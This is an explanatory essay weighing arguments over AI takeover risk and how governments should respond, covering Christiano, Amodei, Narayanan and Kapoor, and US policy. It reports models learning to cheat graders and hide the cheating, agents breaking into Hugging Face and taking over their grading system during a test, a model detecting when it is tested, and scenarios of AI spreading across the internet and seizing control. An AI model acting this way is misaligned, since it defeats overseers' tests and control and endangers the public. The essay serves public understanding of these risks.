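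Harsher penalties help only up to a point. In this example, a penalty of more than 4 points would make careful cheating less rewarding than honesty. But a cheat that the grader catches once in 100 tries would need a penalty of more than 49 points, and then a single false accusation would cancel the average reward from about 100 honest attempts. Better detection would work if developers could build it. The outcome also depends on whether the model comes across the careful cheat during training, and Christiano claims only that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them.

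Cheating can lead to seeking power. If a model pursues high scores in the outside world, the most reliable way to get one may be to control whatever sets the score. People who might notice and correct the score then become an obstacle. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting site Hugging Face during a test and ended up in control of the system that was grading them. Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt. He says the agents did not go as far as treating humans as obstacles to overcome or aiming to take over completely. He calls the harm from such incidents so far "very small-scale", but he worries about the same kind of failure in the AI systems of 2028, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026).

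He doesn't think his own invention, reinforcement learning from human feedback, will solve this. People judge a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. He told reporters that the method is very difficult to scale up and "will probably break down at some point". He also runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on a theoretical backup in case present methods fail, and puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

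If this premise is true, good test results are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a model that has learned to hide its cheating passes the tests just as an honest model does.

The blogger Zvi, who largely agrees with Christiano, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that an AI which has compromised its graders has a reason to protect the compromise, and that protecting it could mean taking control of more and more. This is his answer to the many people who will accept the earlier points but doubt that a model which tampers with its marks would go on to seize anything larger. He also lists several ways such an episode could end better. The AI might get its reward and have no further use for control, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage. The July agents stopped short of that stage,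 so their behavior doesn't show whether an AI would go on to take more control.

### Billions of fast agents

Christiano says that if progress continues for four more years at its pace since 2018, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, think far faster and pursue their goals relentlessly. He accepts that the pace can't last forever but sees no evidence that it will slow within those four years.

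That many copies of one model could do a lot of work, but they would also be likely to share the same flaws, because they share the same training. A bank has a second clerk check the first clerk's books, which works because the two are rarely dishonest in the same way at the same time. Two copies of a flawed model may well be, so one might not catch the other's misconduct.

In Christiano's takeover scenario, AI systems gain control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, and each gain makes the next one easier. They would do best if people were distracted, or if the systems people rely on were already compromised. He expects AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. If he is right about AI systems' numbers and skills, an attempt could succeed, and he thinks there is some risk of that as early as 2027.

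### Stopping late

Christiano argues that a plan to stop once the danger is plain could fail, largely because of theft. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If a company builds a very powerful model and holds it back for safety, he thinks there is a good chance that the model, or the methods for building it, will leak or be stolen. The company would then be in a close race with a less careful rival, and its restraint would no longer protect anybody.

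He also doubts that companies' risk assessments are good enough to show when things are starting to go wrong. By that stage, anyone who gave up AI would be at a disadvantage against those who kept using it. So he would probably slow down now and use the time to build the security and governance that a later stop would need. If he is right, governments can't rely on a plan to act once the danger is clear.

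The main objection is that companies and states would react long before control was lost, and to some extent they have reacted already. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would let officials suspend dangerous development or require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

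Such reactions may be too weak because each week that one company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI released Astra even though safety testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe, partly because the model could detect about half the time that it was in a test. Governments have been inconsistent too. In September President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Christiano says the risk is "exceptionally high" even after allowing for realistic policy responses.

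However, all of these reactions were to small harms. A disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars but left people in charge could change politics within a week, so a lot depends on whether one would happen before people lost control. Christiano's argument gives some reason to doubt that it would, because an AI that saw people as a source of interference would do better not to alarm them.

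### What a coin flip measures

Christiano's estimates are easy to mix up because they cover different events under different conditions. The one-year figures come from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi quotes at length.

| Christiano's estimate | Of what | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | No date attached | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
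| "Exceptionally high", no figure | AI takeover | No date attached | Realistic policy responses |
| About 1 in 3 | Superintelligence exists | Within a year | Development does not slow |
| Nearer 10% than 1% | Loss of control | Within a year | None stated |
| "Significantly more" than 10% | Loss of control | Within a year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much |

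The conditions are easily dropped when the estimate is repeated, as the hedge in the Institute's letter was. El Diario de Sonora reported the coin-flip estimate as the chance of a takeover in the coming years and omitted the condition that AI is built as fast as possible.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at over 10%. His figure is consistent with Christiano's, because people could survive a takeover.

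Critics first object that such numbers are personal judgements, and Christiano agrees. He says there is no quantitative model to consult and no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events that would show how often disaster followed. A weather forecaster's "10% chance of rain" is partly a judgement too, but anyone can count how often it rained on the days she said it. Nobody can do that for an event that would happen at most once. His coin-flip estimate shows how strongly one well-informed person expects a takeover. It doesn't measure agreement among experts, and it isn't additional evidence for his premises, because it is his summary of the evidence for them.

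Still, the lack of a reference class doesn't justify a low number. An estimate of 1% is also a personal judgement, and a company that carries on developing AI is in effect making one too. Christiano's record helps a little here, since he says his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress than actually happened.

The four premises also depend on one another. If the first is wrong and AI research doesn't speed up, the billions of agents will arrive later, developers will have longer to repair their training methods, and a late stop may still come in time. If research does speed up, the other three premises become more likely. Multiplying the four probabilities as if they were independent would therefore give too low a figure, such as about 41% if each premise were 80% likely.

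Christiano treats the acceleration as uncertain. If nobody slows down, he sees about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year and well over a 1 in 10 chance of losing control. Assuming that losing control requires superintelligence, he must expect it to happen in well over 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrives. His one-year risk estimate isn't higher mainly because he sees a 2 in 3 chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year. That would be less reassuring over a longer period, and he says much of the risk comes after the first year.

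### Why people who build AI ask for a slower pace

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that Christiano would like to see slow down, and says he also wants to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face break-in showed him how a swarm of agents could behave. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same poor alignment could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

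In 2023 he saw little sense in a slowdown, because he did not know what anyone would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers want to understand. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

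His plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Many of his colleagues and competitors agree. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's essay. Rodriguez's point about rivals explains why the companies don't simply slow down on their own. Each may prefer a slower race, but none wants to slow down first, so they ask for a rule that binds them all.

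Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, the day Burnham read the Institute's conclusion to MPs. In it, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that with the right choices it can be very small. Christiano also thinks the risk depends on what people do, but he is far less confident that anyone knows which choices would be enough.

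The sequel proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. The speed limit is the most novel. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

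A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Neither wait limits how much a model can improve in each round. The longer wait would mainly guarantee people some time to study a model before it influences its successor.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone was obeying. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the proposal with Cold War arms treaties, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies. That could work where companies cooperate, but Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says they are not yet giving evaluators the full access they promised. It would be harder still in China. *The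 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, notes that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's first essay as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

Some critics see the first essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. A six-week delay is some evidence against that, since Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Others think he asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

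Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Zvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes companies can build it safely nor how he would find out if he were wrong. Christiano's argument about training makes the lack of a way to find out more serious, because a model that had learned to hide its cheating would produce the same reassuring test results as a safe one.

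## The case that change will be slow enough to govern

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they disagree with Christiano about what follows. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that AI can become much more capable while people and institutions keep the power.

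The "normal" technologies to which Arvind Narayanan compares AI include electricity and the internet, so the word does not mean minor. He expects AI to transform mental work much as earlier machines transformed physical work. But he says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that this will take decades, because so many things have to go right before a better model changes the economy.

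### Four stages at four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to society into four stages, which Narayanan illustrated with programming in his slides for a World Bank conference. First comes the invention of a new method, such as the large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Somebody then builds a product with it, such as an editor that helps people write code. Early users adopt the product, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt to it.

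Faster invention makes little difference if the later stages take longest. Suppose an advance takes 2 years to invent, 3 to turn into products and 15 to spread through the economy. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall only from 20 years to 18.2.

People who expect slow change cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

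Products are also slow to build when their mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, learned the game in hours by playing against itself, where losing did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, which further improved the driving. But that took over two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. A tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the clues it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point the doctor no longer needed the warning.

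Even some people who think general AI has already arrived see little change. The economics blog Noahpinion says it is "certainly here" but that "the world remains much the same".

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, rejects this account. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. One obvious reason to doubt the precedent is that electricity could not redesign a factory, while an AI that learned a job as a new employee does might do much of the adapting itself. If that cut the 15 years of spreading in the example to 5, the total would drop to about 8 years.

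Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. A cleverer program still needs a regulator's approval. This argument is persuasive for air traffic control and hospitals, but less so for a new software company with no old equipment and few rules to follow.

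### Control outside the model

Christiano's worry starts with what training teaches a model to pursue. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training can make models better behaved, but they don't want safety to depend on it. They also don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival.

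Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the methods engineers already use on other unreliable machinery. A company can limit an agent to the files its task requires, make its actions reversible, and monitor it with a simpler, more dependable system. A circuit breaker can halt the agent when it passes a set threshold, as stock exchanges have halted trading since the flash crash of 2010. Other controls come from outside the company. Cruise, a self-driving car firm, was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence and fell behind, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its approach to safety was a large part of the reason.

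They also expect organisations to test AI on small jobs before trusting it with big ones. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

Christiano would point out that a model that had learned to hide its cheating could pass these early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers can look for deception by examining a model's internals and by using other AI systems to detect it. If both methods fail, the outside controls still apply.

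The argument is weakest for the companies that build AI. A hospital can wait until others have tested a new model, but the developer is the first to use it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, when, according to this argument, developers would catch bad behaviour safely.

### Why they prefer resilience to restraint

Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand a shock and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nonproliferation, limiting who can obtain powerful AI, partly because a model often has no information about how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud later, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can likewise screen orders without knowing whether AI helped the customer.

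In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restraint would last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. They accept that those months could help defenders, so they don't object much to voluntary testing before release. But a government that wanted to keep advanced AI from spreading for years would need more and more control over what people could build and publish. If a breakthrough then made training cheap, a country that had relied on those restrictions would have few other defences.

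Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals by whether each would still help if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. Early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help in any case. Openly released models and a variety of competing regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these last two measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model once the public has copies of it.

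This argument is aimed at drastic measures against an AI takeover. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell notes that it does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor call a takeover a "speculative" risk because its true probability may be zero, and they compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The comparison works only if the evidence about AI also arrives in time. Astronomers had seven years to take more measurements, but the AI Security Institute has warned that the signs of recursive self-improvement may come too late.

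### Other grounds for doubt

Several other people expect slower or more limited progress for different reasons, so any of them could be right even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

Ramez Naam, a technology investor and author, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that AI progress has not compounded. He reads the results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat. If he is right, an intelligence explosion has not begun. But his evidence covers only past progress, and even steady progress could be too fast for legislators.

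Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on Naam being right, because they think an AI improving its own design would still face obstacles in the outside world. They are less sure of this than of the rest of their case. In a footnote to their 2025 guide to the essay, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. He still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

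In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. Reed's reason is that an AI needs a supply of problems to get good at solving them, and the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world. This would limit what AI can do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe limits on its effects. The argument is more reassuring about running a company than about hacking, because a developer can generate endless hacking targets for practice inside a data centre.

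In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works well enough to predict what its actions will do. If he is right, today's methods will stop short of human-level AI. But he expects other methods to reach it, so his view is a reason to expect it later, and perhaps from a different laboratory. His view also leaves open how much damage a system could do without reaching human level.

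The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable because they make things up and do badly on cases unlike those in their training. In September he disputed that OpenAI's Astra was general AI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*, 2026). Unreliable AI would spread slowly among careful users, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But it would not necessarily be safer, because a system that often misunderstands its instructions is more likely to delete the wrong files. Unreliability also does not rule out long stretches of independent work. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues wrote of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

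### What the long forecasts measure

Surveys of experts seem to support the slower view, but the dates they give depend heavily on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) about AGI. A system counted as AGI only if it was on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and outperformed 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

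In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These figures are less reassuring than a date of 2050 suggests. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives about a 1 in 5 chance of AGI by 2039, within the working lives of most people who now write the rules for it. The standard is also much higher than a dangerous system would need to meet. An AI that was better at programming and hacking than nearly everyone would still fail it if it were a mediocre therapist. Looser standards produce earlier dates. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a forecasting question that defined "human-machine intelligence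 parity" by exam results, and forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the panel and Christiano, who sees about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. A superintelligence would easily meet the panel's standard, apart from the conditions on price and sale. The panel also doesn't clearly support the view that AI is a "normal" technology. When the Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be about as important as electricity and a 35% chance that it would be more important, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans.

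Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because research and forecasting take different skills, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out. The record so far suggests that forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

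Something similar happened during the 2026 survey, when the Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Eighteen days later, the research organisation METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours. The Institute remarked in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

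### Harms that do not wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of these failed forecasts, because they are predicting AI's social effects. They point to Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who in 2021 described AI in 2026. They found his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he conceded that he had been wrong about the social effects. One person's record is weak evidence, but it supports their distinction between AI's technical progress and its effects on society.

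The distinction is little help against harms that need only one user. The journalist Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's reply on government intervention. Thompson agrees with them about jobs but is far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. Unreliability is also less of an obstacle to attackers. A bank would reject an agent that got one payment in 20 wrong, but a criminal might be happy with one that broke into one target in 20. If each attempt is independent, 50 attempts give the criminal about a 92% chance of at least one success.

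They answer that society has absorbed such a change before. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same tools and fuller access to their own systems, so the tools became a core part of defence. In the early years of internet attacks, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Even so, the remedy was better software and faster repairs, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

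That reply is good where defenders can find and fix a flaw in time, and where society can recover if they don't. It is much weaker against an irreversible loss of control. It also relies on governments and other institutions to do work they have mostly neglected. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American federal government isn't known for the patient coordination that resilience requires. The slowness that delays AI's effects on the economy can also delay the defences, so a hospital that needs ten years to adopt AI may take nearly as long to protect itself from other people's AI.

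## The case that the warnings point policy the wrong way

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have more time than the warnings imply. Other critics think the warnings direct governments to the wrong problem, however much time there is. President Trump's administration is more worried about slowing AI development than about AI itself. Critics of the technology industry think talk of a future catastrophe helps companies escape blame for harm they already do. Researchers led by Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, think people could lose control slowly, through ordinary business decisions that no safety test would catch.

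These critics would struggle to agree on policy, because the administration wants few new rules and the industry's critics want many. Kulveit's group also sees the race that the administration hopes to win as one of the causes of the danger.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His main argument, in Roll Call's transcript *Remarks* (2025), was that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He complained that European privacy law burdened small firms with endless legal costs. Fixed costs do favour large companies. A legal bill of $5 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 25% for one with $20 million.

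Vance said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", according to *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025). But the United States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed the summit's joint statement (Associated Press, 2025). Supporters at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a case for "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try things without first asking officials.

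The administration released its AI Action Plan later in 2025. The official summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

Trump put the position more bluntly in September 2026, after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), he also claimed that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The day before, he had told reporters that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", which Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) quoted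 approvingly.

The argument behind these statements is that advanced AI will give the leading country a large economic and military advantage. On this view, American rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so each new rule brings Chinese dominance closer. In IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), the commentator Bill O'Reilly interprets Trump as expecting China to turn AI into a weapon and "dominate the world" if it develops advanced AI first.

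Amodei also fears a Chinese lead, so the disagreement is largely about how much harm and how much good a slowdown would do. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 40% and cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 5%. Slowing down is then worthwhile if losing control would be more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. But if China carries on as recklessly as before, American restraint might cut the risk only to 9%, and losing control would have to be more than 20 times as bad. The administration's case is therefore much stronger against a slowdown by America alone than against one that China joins. It also depends on Trump being right that the worst things "won't happen", because being first doesn't help a country that can't control what it has built.

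Some of the administration's claims and policies are hard to reconcile with the argument. Trump says that America leads every other country "by a lot". A country two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be well in front, so the argument weakens as the lead grows. His government also lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. One possible defence is that these sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, which would fit Vance's aim of making American AI the world's standard.

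In reply, Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) complains that once technological primacy counts as a matter of national security, the administration can oppose any slowdown as dangerous. It's hard to see what evidence about AI could justify a slowdown on those terms. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and would presumably gain from lighter regulation, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

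### A president as the guardrail

Trump says the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that his administration has stopped Anthropic from doing bad or "potentially bad" things. The Pentagon did try to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and one of the company's more advanced models was temporarily banned. So he accepts limits on AI companies when the president chooses them, but objects to rules that would apply no matter who is president.

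A president can act faster than a legislature, but only on what he knows. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, as De Zoete and Burnikell warned in their letter, and the US government spends little to find it. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Existing criminal law also applies mainly after the damage is done, which is too late if nobody can reverse it.

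The same difficulty affects the Carolina Principles, a non-binding agreement that the administration secured from all the G20 countries in August 2026. Townhall summarises them as advice to avoid new AI regulators, rely on existing laws for each industry where possible, and keep new rules for harms that are new and "demonstrated". That is sensible for biased hiring software, but an irreversible loss of control would be demonstrated only once it had happened, too late for new rules to prevent it. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would ask the same countries to go much further.

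The position has softened a little since September, or at least become less uniform. Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, and at a summit in China in November he called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful". *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that his AI task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet. In the late-September poll of 2,140 American adults that IBTimes UK cites, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

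He has also changed the vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and VOA now calls the technology "SI". An American official who mentions super intelligence may therefore mean a chatbot rather than the superintelligence that Christiano fears.

A government that shared the administration's view would immediately approve power stations and data centres, help its companies sell AI abroad, and prosecute specific abuses under existing law. It would refuse to create a new regulator or sign a treaty limiting AI development.

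### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Vance finds it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies beg the government to regulate them, and he suspects "a Trojan horse". Many of the industry's critics on the left share his suspicion but favor the opposite response.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, wrote a 2023 *Scientific American* essay whose title urged readers to focus on the real harm AI causes "over the end-of-humanity hype". Harms raised in this debate include biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, treats the power a few technology companies already hold as the urgent problem. In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one AI expert said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

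The argument combines a claim about motive with a claim about attention. The claim about motive is that a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end civilisation is also advertising the product's power. The company can then offer itself as the expert on the danger and propose rules that it can afford to follow but its rivals can't. This motive is a good reason to check the companies' evidence, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false.

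*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through such arguments premise by premise and finds the causal steps weak. One of them is that talk of catastrophe increases hype and investment. The paper argues that it is simpler to suppose ChatGPT increased investment, and the faster development then made people worry more. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms. The market's response to Amodei's first essay doesn't fit the hype theory well either, since shares slipped the following Monday at the prospect of slower building. However, that was one morning's trading, and investors may react differently to a call for a slowdown than to a vague remark about AI's power.

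### Testing the claim of distraction

The claim about attention is easier to test, at least as it applies to the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

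In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's dangers and benefits. In the last experiment, they judged separately whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

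If existential warnings crowd out other concerns, people who read them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The clearest effect was on existential risk itself, where the headlines raised people's rating of what AI could do by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. For immediate harms the results were mixed:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Significant after correction? |
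|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by luck even if none were true. The fall of 0.42 is what the distraction theory predicts, but it narrowly missed the threshold (0.051 against 0.05) and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The paper's title is a little too firm for these results, and "no consistent sign of distraction" would be more accurate. Still, if existential headlines regularly displaced people's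 other worries, a pattern should appear somewhere in the table. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

None of this is strong evidence about legislators. Someone filling in a survey can rate every danger nine out of ten, because a high rating for one doesn't lower the others. A parliamentary committee that holds 20 hearings a year and uses eight for runaway AI has only 12 left for everything else, however much its members care about biased software. Money and expert staff are also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas and funding. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of lobbying.

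Better evidence would compare the time, money and laws that legislatures devoted to present harms before and after existential warnings became prominent. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT drew attention to both kinds of risk at about the same time. At least some legislators saw the danger of distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also accepted that a catastrophe couldn't be ruled out.

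Fear of extinction may not hold attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has failed to produce a lasting public movement, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, campaigners who mainly fear a catastrophe might get further by talking about the harms that Bender and Hanna want to discuss.

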